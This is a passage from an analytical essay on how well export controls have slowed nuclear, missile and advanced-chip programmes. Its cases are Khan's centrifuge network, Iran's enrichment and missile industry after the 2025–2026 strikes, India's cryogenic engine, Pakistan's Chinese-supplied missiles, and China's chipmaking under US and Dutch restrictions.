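The delay argument assumes that buying is faster than building. In his 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that, for centrifuges, buying has often been slower. His main case is the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge designs from Europe for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

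Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and came without the designers' practical know-how. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to follow these plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simple machine on their own. By the delay formula, refusing Pakistan the European designs would have made it four years faster.

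That claim is probably too strong, because the Pakistani machine was more complicated than the ones in the two-year average. Montgomery also observes that the states seeking help are often those least able to use it, so Pakistan might have needed more than two years on its own. Still, the figures show that a purchase can tie a weak programme to a design it cannot master.

Buying from Khan also let other governments see what the buyers were doing. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network and knew by 2000 that it was shipping to Libya, and in 2003 they had a ship carrying parts there intercepted. The discovery led to tighter export controls, and knowledge of the machines helped saboteurs attack Iran's plants. Montgomery therefore counts the spread of centrifuges as a success for non-proliferation. North Korea fits his argument less well, since it chose a better design from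 Khan and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. He notes that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed up that test.

In this account, controls work partly by pushing buyers towards sellers who are unreliable and easy to watch. A country that never tries to buy avoids both problems, and that seems to describe about two-thirds of Kemp's cases. Montgomery himself asks whether other governments learn from controls on a piece of equipment that it is worth having, and whether selling it might give the seller more leverage, because the buyer would stay dependent and have less reason to invent its own.

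Montgomery expects newer technologies such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence and satellite imagery to make little net difference. He argues that a technology changes nothing until people acquire it, use it and fit it into an existing programme, and that other governments respond in the meantime. AI, for example, might speed up work on centrifuge parts, but it might also help analysts find the sites where a country makes them. His evidence is mostly that earlier waves of technology did not produce a wave of new nuclear states. This is reasonable evidence, but the small number of such states could also reflect Kemp's explanation that most governments do not want the bomb.

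| | What counts as success | Result | What export controls still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp | Centrifuges able to make weapons material | About two-thirds of programmes succeeded with small resources or without outside help | Limit high-performance machines and other routes; worsen existing weaknesses |
| Hymans | A working bomb | 7 of 7 projects begun before 1970; 3 of 10 begun later | Little; they were weak when the slowdown began |
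| Montgomery | Faster progress than without the foreign technology | Help from Khan's network slowed Pakistan, Iran and Libya | Make buying harder and, with intelligence work, expose the buyer |

### Iran

Iran has both bought centrifuge technology and built its own. It obtained its first centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network, and some of the parts were used or broken. Iranian engineers recognised that the machine was poor but, as Montgomery recounts, they could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, 24 years after the start date in Hymans's list.

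Export controls were one of several things that slowed Iran during those 24 years. They made parts harder to get, particularly after Khan's network was exposed. But Iran also started from a bad design, was slow to set up its own manufacturing and, in Montgomery's judgement, managed the programme poorly. Foreign governments later sabotaged its plants, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Nobody has found a convincing way to divide the delay among these causes, and Iran, which denies ever seeking a bomb, may not always have been in a hurry.

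Iran expanded its enrichment program despite the delay. It had 19,000 centrifuges when Jenkins wrote, during the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. He asked whether it made sense to insist on deep cuts in that number if controls could never be more than a hurdle. The deal did restrict Iran's centrifuges, and it capped enrichment at 3.67%.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran exceeded the enrichment cap in 2019, then reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and going from 60% to 90% is a much shorter step than going from natural uranium to 60%. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, plus 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to IAEA figures in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

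Suppliers did not relax their rules on enrichment between 2018 and 2025, and sanctions made every kind of foreign purchase harder, yet Iran's enrichment level rose sixteenfold. Controls may have slowed the growth, but Iran already had the plants, uranium and engineers, and how it used them depended on its government's decisions. The deal had addressed those decisions directly, which export rules cannot do.

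### The strikes and what the IAEA can no longer see

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month.

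The Iranian news site Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA director general's November 2026 report, describes what followed. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not rule out that nuclear material had gone missing.

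A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful* (2026), and American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging fire in mid-November. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported an American strike on an Iranian missile site on 17 November and Iranian drone attacks in the Gulf.

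The IAEA can now confirm very little. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reported that its inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have not had access to the enrichment sites. Before June 2025 they were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the 440.9 kg remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but inspectors do not know where it is or what condition it is in.

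No inspector has ever seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reported that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran has stored its 60% uranium. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels but cannot show whether the plant contains uranium.

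None of this proves that Iran is making a weapon. The agency has said it cannot conclude that there has been no diversion, because it lacks access. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in either year's strikes. That does not rule out work at a plant the agency has never found.

In September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voted against adopting the agenda for Grossi's October briefing to the Council, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Eleven members voted in favour, and the meeting went ahead. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said inspectors will not return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

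The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment programme, which half a century of supplier controls had not prevented. They had other options, including a return to negotiated limits, but the strikes show that they no longer expected refusing sales to be enough. Once Iran could make its own centrifuges and had a large stock of enriched uranium, tighter export rules could slow repairs or further expansion but could not take away what Iran already had.

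Air strikes could hit the buildings, and they may have ended enrichment at the known sites for now. They also left the IAEA unable to track the uranium, which is the part of the programme that matters most for a bomb and the easiest to move. Strikes cannot remove what Iranian engineers have learned since 1985, although they can kill some of them. If Kemp is right about how little a basic programme needs, Iran could start again on a small scale without importing much, and the work would be hard to detect.

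The two rounds of bombing could either weaken or strengthen the motive to seek nuclear weapons. Jenkins suggested that states stay out of the nuclear club partly because latecomers "cannot be sure of getting in unscathed", and the bombing will have strengthened that fear. But Kemp's most difficult cases are states that believe their existence is at stake, and Iran's leaders have much more reason to believe that now than in 2014.

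## Missiles and rockets built under the missile regime

Missiles are a more direct test of export controls than enrichment is. No general treaty bans missiles and no international inspectors count them, so missile and rocket programmes were slowed mostly by refused sales, the sanctions behind those refusals, or their own troubles. India, Pakistan and Iran all kept building after the MTCR began in 1987. It is hard to establish how much the refusals delayed them, and only one Indian case allows even a rough calculation.

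### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns gases chilled until they turn liquid. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for the upper stage of its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), a rocket meant to lift heavy satellites towards an orbit 36,000 km above the Equator. According to The Wire Science, an Indian publication, ISRO began developing the rocket alone in 1986 but then chose to work with a foreign partner instead.

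The partner was Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency's trading arm. The January 1991 contract covered two flight-ready stages, an option on three more, and the technology to make them in India. *The Indo Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, puts the contract's value at $120 million, while the Los Angeles Times (1993) gave an estimate of $350 million that included training. In June 1992, according to the news agency PTI, the chairman of India's space commission still expected delivery in 1995, with Russia building two engines and ISRO building all later ones.

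Russia did not yet belong to the MTCR, so the Guidelines did not bind it, but American pressure stopped the deal. In a May 1992 statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department said that all the MTCR's members had judged the sale inconsistent with the Guidelines and that American law required sanctions. Washington barred trade with both ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. It also offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and a part in the International Space Station if Russia dropped the contract. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space team in the talks, later told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with Washington would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) adds that he saw the chance to remove a future competitor in satellite launches.

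In July 1993 Russia told India that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the rocket engine technology or the equipment to produce it. Glavkosmos said it had already handed over about 80% of the technology, but an American diplomatic source said India could not complete the engines without the rest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Each had a reason to make its claim. Russia then sold India finished engines without the know-how. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) puts the number at six, while The Wire Science lists four qualified engines and two mock-ups.

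ISRO started its own cryogenic project in April 1994, according to SP's Aviation. The GSLV first flew in April 2001 on a Russian engine. The first flight with an Indian-built stage failed in April 2010, and the next attempt succeeded on 5 January 2014, almost 20 years after the project began.

Those 20 years are the time to build, not the delay. To get the delay we have to guess when ISRO would have flown an Indian-built engine if Russia had kept its promise. The 1992 plan and the flight dates in Deccan Herald's *GSLV chronology* (2014) allow several guesses:

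| Assumption about the original contract | First Indian-built engine flies | Delay to January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian production starts as soon as the Russian engines arrive | 1995 | About 19 years |
| An Indian engine is ready for the GSLV's first flight | April 2001 | Almost 13 years |
| Russian engines power two flights and an Indian one the third | September 2004 | A little over 9 years |
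| India also buys the three optional stages and uses them first | April 2010 | Under 4 years |

The 1995 date is too early because the rest of the rocket was not flying by then, though the dispute over the engine may have delayed it. The September 2004 date follows the original plan most closely, so nine years is a reasonable central estimate and thirteen is a high one.

The refusal may account for even less than nine years of delay. The Space Review attributes much of the lost time to the denial of technology, but it also describes the later obstacles as purely technological, and a team trained by Russians could have run into some of them too. After the 2010 failure, ISRO spent more than three years and ran about 35 ground tests before returning to the launch pad.

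The refusal also delayed India's satellite launches rather than its missiles. American officials feared that India would use the technology in missiles. The Wire Science finds this implausible, because a cryogenic engine takes days to fuel and prepare, and armies need weapons they can fire at short notice. India's separate missile programme continued. By 1996 it had tested a missile that could carry 500 kg roughly 250 to 350 km, and its Agni missiles now fly much further.

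### Pakistan and its Chinese supplier

Pakistan's ballistic missile programme began in the 1980s with Chinese and North Korean help, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for the US Congress, *Pakistan's New Long-Range Missile Development* (2026). China, its main supplier, never withdrew its support. Mohan's *Pakistan's Missile Programme* (2024) recounts that when the United States sanctioned China and Pakistan over transfers of finished Chinese missiles, the two tried to get around the MTCR by transferring technology instead, which let them present the missiles as Pakistani. The restrictions on finished missiles thus led Pakistan to acquire the means of making them from China, which was outside the regime.

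American pressure on the programme was also intermittent. Washington sanctioned Pakistan's National Development Complex, the state body that develops its solid-fuel missiles, in 1998. It lifted the sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism, and imposed new ones in December 2024. Between 2001 and 2024, Pakistan first tested the Shaheen-III, whose range of 2,750 km is about nine times the 300 km at which the MTCR's strictest category begins.

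We cannot compute a delay for Pakistan as we did for India, because there was no date on which the technology stopped arriving. Pakistan's pace probably depended mainly on how quickly it could acquire and absorb Chinese technology. American refusals may have made some parts slower or more expensive to get, but no public record shows by how much.

The 2024 sanctions were a response to Pakistan's work on larger rocket motors. Jonathan Finer, then principal deputy national security adviser, said that if the trend continued Pakistan would be able to strike the United States. The American intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment also warns that, if trends continue, the programme could lead to intercontinental ballistic missiles able to strike the United States. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, two former American officials, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that intelligence agencies had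 concluded that Pakistan was already developing such a missile.

Estimates of the time needed also differ in what they measure. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports, attributed to American officials, that the long-range missile could take up to a decade to complete. CSIS's *U.S. Sanctions on Pakistan’s Missile Program Highlight Nuclear Threats from South Asia* gives "several years to a decade" for a missile that could reach the United States. But Kimball (2025), who attended an official briefing, reports in *Pakistan and the Nuclear Danger in Asia* that a range of more than 3,000 km could be reached "within a decade". A 3,000 km range is only 250 km longer than the Shaheen-III's and far too short to reach the United States. Pakistan could therefore pass 3,000 km within a decade and still be many years from an intercontinental missile.

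Pakistan denies that it wants a missile that can reach the United States. Its Foreign Ministry said in December 2024 that the country's nuclear programme was defensive and not directed against the United States. Zamir Akram, a retired ambassador who advises the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, gave other possible reasons for a longer range: reaching Indian missiles based far out in the Indian Ocean, or building a space launcher or an anti-satellite weapon. He also said that Pakistan could not accept any limits on its missile programme. Pakistan turned down American proposals to share information about missile tests and to limit the tests.

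Two Pakistani analysts, Zohaib Altaf and Nimra Javed, argue in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why India, Not Pakistan, Is the More Likely Candidate for ICBM Development* that an intercontinental missile would make no sense for a country in Pakistan's position. They point out that Pakistan has entered 24 International Monetary Fund programmes and that the United States holds about 16% of the Fund's votes. If they are right, debt limits Pakistan's missile programme more than export controls do. Mohan expects the 2024 sanctions to have little effect because Pakistan relies so heavily on China. Kimball reports that American officials designed the sanctions only to slow the programme.

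### What Iran copied and what it makes

Iran decided in the 1980s that it had to make its own missiles, because Iraq was firing missiles at its cities and Iran had little to fire back. It began by buying them from North Korea, which, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program*, delivered the first Scud-B missiles in July 1987 and sent 90 to 100 within seven months. Iran also offered to help pay for North Korea's missile programme in exchange for the technology.

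Most of Iran's liquid-fuel missiles are based on these purchases. The Shahab-1 and Shahab-2 derive from Soviet Scuds, and the longer-range Shahab-3 derives from a North Korean missile, according to NTI's *Iran Missile Overview*. A separate line of solid-fuel missiles grew out of artillery rockets. USIP's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* reports that Iranian engineers have since extended the range of the designs Iran bought, and that the country now makes its own missiles but still imports some key components. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Ballistic Missile and Space Launch Programs* describes Iran as increasingly self-sufficient in short-range missiles but probably still dependent on suppliers such as North Korea.

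Israel and the United States have since tried to destroy the industry. Iran rebuilt its stocks faster than expected after the 12-day war of June 2025. The strikes in the 2026 war went much further. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites hit between 2024 and 2026, along with dozens of supporting sites. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran could no longer make missiles.

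Iran was making ballistic missiles again within months. *Iran Is Producing Ballistic Missiles Again*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried in Mint, reports that American officials think production resumed at a low rate around mid-June, using stockpiled components in underground plants. By November, a Western official put output at up to 50 missiles a month, about half the prewar rate, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. The same official thought Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles left. American intelligence put the number at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence, according to Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*.

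Lamson, a former CIA analyst, thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles from parts finished before the war, but would have to rebuild its industry before it could make new parts or better designs. At 50 missiles a month, enough parts for 200 would last four months, while enough for 2,000 would last more than three years. Steady output through 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the factories had recovered.

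In October 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, published a satellite-imagery study that found the solid-fuel production lines at three of Iran's largest missile centres still idle, according to VTC News' Vietnamese report *Điều gì giúp Iran duy trì năng lực sản xuất tên lửa?*. The institute thought a site could restart within a year if Iran obtained the equipment. The VTC News report also cites Daniel Salisbury of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who says Iran's arms industry still needs foreign materials, electronics and precision machinery. War damage may have increased that need.

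Export controls have more hold over Iran's missiles than over the enriched uranium it already has, because Iran uses its missiles up. By one estimate, it fired at least 2,200 between late February and mid-November 2026, or about 260 a month, more than five times its reported output in November. Croucher concludes that foreign supply lines will now decide the fight over the arsenal. The American naval blockade is hampering those supplies, but the bombing came first, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall in output each has caused.

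### When a missile counts as indigenous

All three programmes relied on foreign parts or knowledge. Governments prefer to call such programmes "indigenous", which tends to hide that reliance. ISRO calls the stage it flew in 2014 the "Indigenous Cryogenic Stage", and Indian engineers did build it. But ISRO had already flown Russian engines for years and, if Glavkosmos was telling the truth, had received most of the Russian technology before the contract collapsed.

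Calling a missile homegrown can also be a way around the rules, as in the 1990s, when China and Pakistan could hide a sale by calling the missile Pakistani. Iranian officials claim self-reliance to deter their enemies. Lamson thinks their claims to have kept up production since the strikes are probably bluster, based at most on assembling old parts. In April 2026, American officials had the opposite incentive, to play down Iran's production, because the White House wanted to show that the war had worked.

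Whether a missile is really homemade affects what we conclude about export controls. If Pakistan could build the Shaheen-III alone, stricter controls would have achieved little. If it still needed Chinese engineers and parts, the controls failed because a major supplier did not cooperate, and bringing China into a stricter agreement might have helped. Mohan thinks Pakistan is now largely self-sufficient in solid-fuel missile technology but still needs outside help with guidance and with bringing a warhead back through the atmosphere. Refusing to supply Pakistan might therefore have worked in 1995 but could do much less today, except in those two areas.

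How a programme fares after its foreign supply stops is a better test than the label. Russia's withdrawal from the Indian contract comes closest to this test, since we know the date, what was refused and when India managed without it. Even there, the estimate ranged from under 4 years to 19, depending on what we assumed about a contract that nobody carried out. For most programmes, outsiders do not know what arrived, when, or whether the engineers needed it. In Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, Lamson says that even analysts with access to classified information can have extremely low confidence in their estimates of Iran's missile stocks. Estimating how many missiles Iran would have had under weaker controls is harder still.

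### The case that controls slowed missile programmes

Several assessments nevertheless credit the controls with slowing missile programmes. USIP's *CRS Report on Iran's Missile and Space Programs*, which reproduces a Congressional Research Service analysis, says that stricter enforcement of export controls and wider sanctions have "reportedly slowed Iran's efforts". The reasoning is that the controls made it harder, though not impossible, for Iran to get the best components, so it had to spend time looking for gaps in the rules or sellers willing to break them. This is plausible, and the delay formula describes the same mechanism. But "reportedly" means that the analysts were passing on a judgement, not measuring the slowdown.

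The Arms Control Association's overview of the MTCR makes the broader claim that the regime slowed or stopped several programmes, including Condor II, a missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. This approach starts from programmes that ended or struggled after 1987 and attributes part of the outcome to the difficulty of buying what they needed and to the stigma the regime attached to them. It shows that refusals and failures often occurred together, but not how many of the programmes would have failed anyway, or how much was due to bargains in which a government gave up its missiles in return for something else.

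Mohan makes the opposite claim, that past sanctions only strengthened cooperation between China and Pakistan and led them to new ways around the controls, but it has the same weakness. The cooperation did continue, but China had its own reasons to arm a rival of India, and Pakistan might have had better missiles sooner if Western companies had also been free to sell to it. The only figure for delay, roughly nine years, is for India's engine. That refusal worked because Russia was short of money and Washington could offer it more than the contract was worth. Washington found no similar offer that persuaded China to stop supplying Pakistan.

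## China's chip industry under export controls

The effects of export controls are easier to evaluate for chips than for missiles, because companies sell chips openly, engineers take them apart, and analysts count the machines that make them. Countries trying to catch up in chipmaking must also match technology that keeps advancing. The best chip factories of 2018 are now several generations out of date.

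### Controls run by a few governments

The American controls began in May 2019 as a punishment for one company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. The Commerce Department put it on its Entity List for selling technology to Iran in breach of sanctions and for obstructing the investigation. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes two ways Huawei got round the listing. American firms could still sell it chips that they made outside the United States, and it designed its own replacements and hired foreign factories to make them, largely on American machines. In 2020 the department closed both routes by claiming authority over chips made with American technology, wherever the factory was. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but its revenue still fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019 and hoped to sell 30 million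 in 2023.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, to its Entity List. It would presume refusal of licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of the 10-nanometre (nm) generation or better. Chipmakers label each generation, or "node", with a number in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. The rule was badly worded because almost no machine is unique to the advanced chips it covered, and factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation to the next. Reuters found that between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

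The US rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered both advanced chips and the means of making them. According to CSIS, Washington wanted to push Chinese factories back to generations older than 14 nm, so it cut off spare parts, software updates and expert advice as well as machines. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

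The United States could not impose these controls alone, because the most important chipmaking machines are Dutch. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China when the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop it. The Netherlands and Japan introduced wider equipment controls in 2023.

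The Dutch rules now block many of ASML's better DUV models too. But Low, Turner and Dean (2026) note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that Chinese factories can still buy one model good enough for advanced chips, and that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling to five Chinese chip companies or servicing the machines they already have. It passed a House committee in April 2026, according to *Конкурент ASML*, a report on the Ukrainian site bin.ua.

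Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres, and the newest American rule restricts this. The rule, which the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under American arms restrictions, including Russia and Iran. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

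The duty continues after delivery, so an operator needs permission before it starts renting its chips to such customers above the threshold. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates and confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

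None of these measures needed a supplier regime's consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list already covered EUV machines, but the Dutch government itself decided, under American pressure, not to license them for China. A few governments can impose such controls because only a few companies make the essential equipment. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of the market for the more advanced DUV machines at 98.7%.

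The arrangement also depends on each government's willingness to cooperate. Paul Triolo, who has followed the Chinese industry for years, wrote in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would press their governments to approve more exports. He thought the two governments were probably puzzled that Washington wanted their help while approving sales of Nvidia's H200, a far more advanced product than the tools in question.

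### Printing finer patterns with older machines

The most important DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). An immersion machine can print 28 nm-class circuits in a single exposure. To print finer circuits, a factory splits one layer of the chip into several simpler patterns and prints them one after another, which is called multiple patterning.

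Chris Mack, a lithography expert and co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, gave the industry's rule of thumb in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. If every immersion exposure costs the same, a layer that needs four costs about a third more than it would with EUV. The rule dates from the start of the switch to EUV, and the break-even point can shift because printing more precisely with EUV takes a higher dose of light, which is expensive.

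Defects also raise costs. Each new pattern has to line up with everything beneath it, so every extra exposure adds another chance for a defect and slows production. Designers can leave more space around the circuits to allow for small errors, but this makes the chip bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The American memory maker Micron made one competitive generation of memory chips, called 1-alpha, entirely on DUV machines, partly by designing the chips around what the machines could do. But memory is much easier to print than a processor because it repeats the same small structure many times. Micron has since adopted EUV as well, and says this helps it fit over 30% more data on each wafer than the previous generation.

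SMIC has used multiple patterning to get well past the point where Washington meant to stop it. According to CSIS, it was selling 7 nm-class chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a more complex SMIC chip of the same class, the Kirin 9000S. The October 2022 rules came too late to prevent this, because SMIC had been developing the process since early 2020 and already had the machines. Taiwan's TSMC, the industry leader, had made 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018. *Semiconductors*, by MERICS, a German think tank on China, therefore puts SMIC roughly five years behind.

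Huawei's Kirin 9030, released in late 2025, moved closer to the density of 5 nm chips, but Tom's Hardware reports measurements showing that SMIC's circuits are still significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Lee reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged the Pro version to perform like a three-year-old flagship Android phone. In early 2026, Triolo warned in American Affairs that nobody had yet produced a clear teardown of a commercial 5 nm-class chip from SMIC, and that the industry in China suspected TSMC was unknowingly making some of these chips through middlemen. TSMC has moved on to 2 nm.

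Mack doubts that 3 nm or 2 nm chips would be economically viable without EUV. But governments have built enrichment plants that no market would support, and Beijing could likewise accept big chips and poor yields for its most important uses. It could not easily make chips in very large numbers that way.

### How much computing power China makes

AI developers need a great many chips, so the important measure is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. Four recent estimates compare Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, with Nvidia or with American producers as a whole. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) deliberately assumes that Huawei produces far more than public estimates suggest. David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, uses figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington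 think tank, expressed in units of Nvidia's B300, a much more powerful chip than Huawei's. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, uses a reported output figure. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer study by the research group Epoch AI.

| Source | Huawei's output | Huawei's total computing power |
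|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 (assumed) | 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Feith | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | 1–2% of the American total of 6.89 million |
| Perry World House | 750,000 of its newest chips in a year | Under 1% of its American competitors' |
| Somala and Bye | Not stated as a number of chips | About 4% of Nvidia's |

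The four estimates agree that Huawei makes a few per cent of what its American rivals make. The Council and Feith both argue for keeping the controls, but Epoch, which mainly publishes data, gives a figure close to the Council's. The Council's forecast that Huawei's share will fall is less certain, because it depends as much on Nvidia's growth as on Huawei's limits. If Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and its share still drops from 5% to 2%, Nvidia's output must grow more than twelvefold in two years, and by even more if Huawei's chips improve.

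The research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, expects Chinese companies to supply 50% of the AI chips sold in China in 2026. The bank Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42% in 2025 to 70% by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the bank also forecasts an 86% market share for domestic companies, a slightly different measure from self-sufficiency.

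These shares can rise even if China makes no more chips than before. Suppose Chinese companies supply 40 units of computing power and foreign companies supply 60, a domestic share of 40%. If imports fall to 17 units and domestic output stays the same, the domestic share rises to 70% while total supply falls from 100 units to 57. Huawei's Eric Xu says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but also that the company cannot make enough to meet demand there, according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei could therefore hold a large share of a market that is short of chips while its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

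### Yields, memory and tools

The number of chips China can make depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Triolo estimates in American Affairs that SMIC has enough ASML machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, and that China could reach nearly 100,000 a month by the end of 2026 with other factories included. He uses an analyst's assumption of 100,000 wafers a year with 30 working AI chips each, which gives 3 million chips a year. Yet he reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten working Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty. At nine per wafer, the same 100,000 wafers would give 900,000 chips.

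On his own capacity figures, however, 100,000 wafers is about one month's production. SMIC could make several million AI chips a year, even at poor yields, if it gave up most of its other advanced production. In practice it has to split its advanced capacity between AI chips and Huawei's phone processors. Neither the yield nor the split is public, which is one reason estimates of Huawei's output differ so much.

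High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. Triolo considers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) the only mainland company with good evidence of a path to making it in meaningful quantities in 2026. He expects CXMT to make mostly older generations and a small amount of HBM3, which American companies already use in chips such as the H100. Huawei has been using memory it stockpiled from South Korean suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimated in June that CXMT gets only about a third as much data capacity from each wafer as its Western competitors, according to Tom's Hardware. The bank attributed about a third of that shortfall to CXMT's older process, so lithography cannot explain all of it. Morgan Stanley still expects CXMT's share of the world supply of ordinary memory (DRAM) to rise from 14% in 2026 to 16% in 2028 because the company is building more factories.

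China has gained most in chipmaking machines other than lithography. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had about 10–15% of their home market. CSIS puts their share at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Their share is about 40% for machines that etch circuits and lay down thin films. CSIS thinks the gains probably come mainly from factories making older kinds of chip. According to American Affairs, officials began in late 2025 to reject plans for new factories with less than 50% Chinese equipment, except where no Chinese machine is good enough. Lithography is the largest exception.

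### China's own lithography machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the state's original choice, was due to finish a 28 nm-class DUV machine in late 2022 but delivered the first one to SMIC about three years late. Beijing has since spread the work across more companies. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion machines after absorbing teams from the earlier developers. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong. Both reports appear in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

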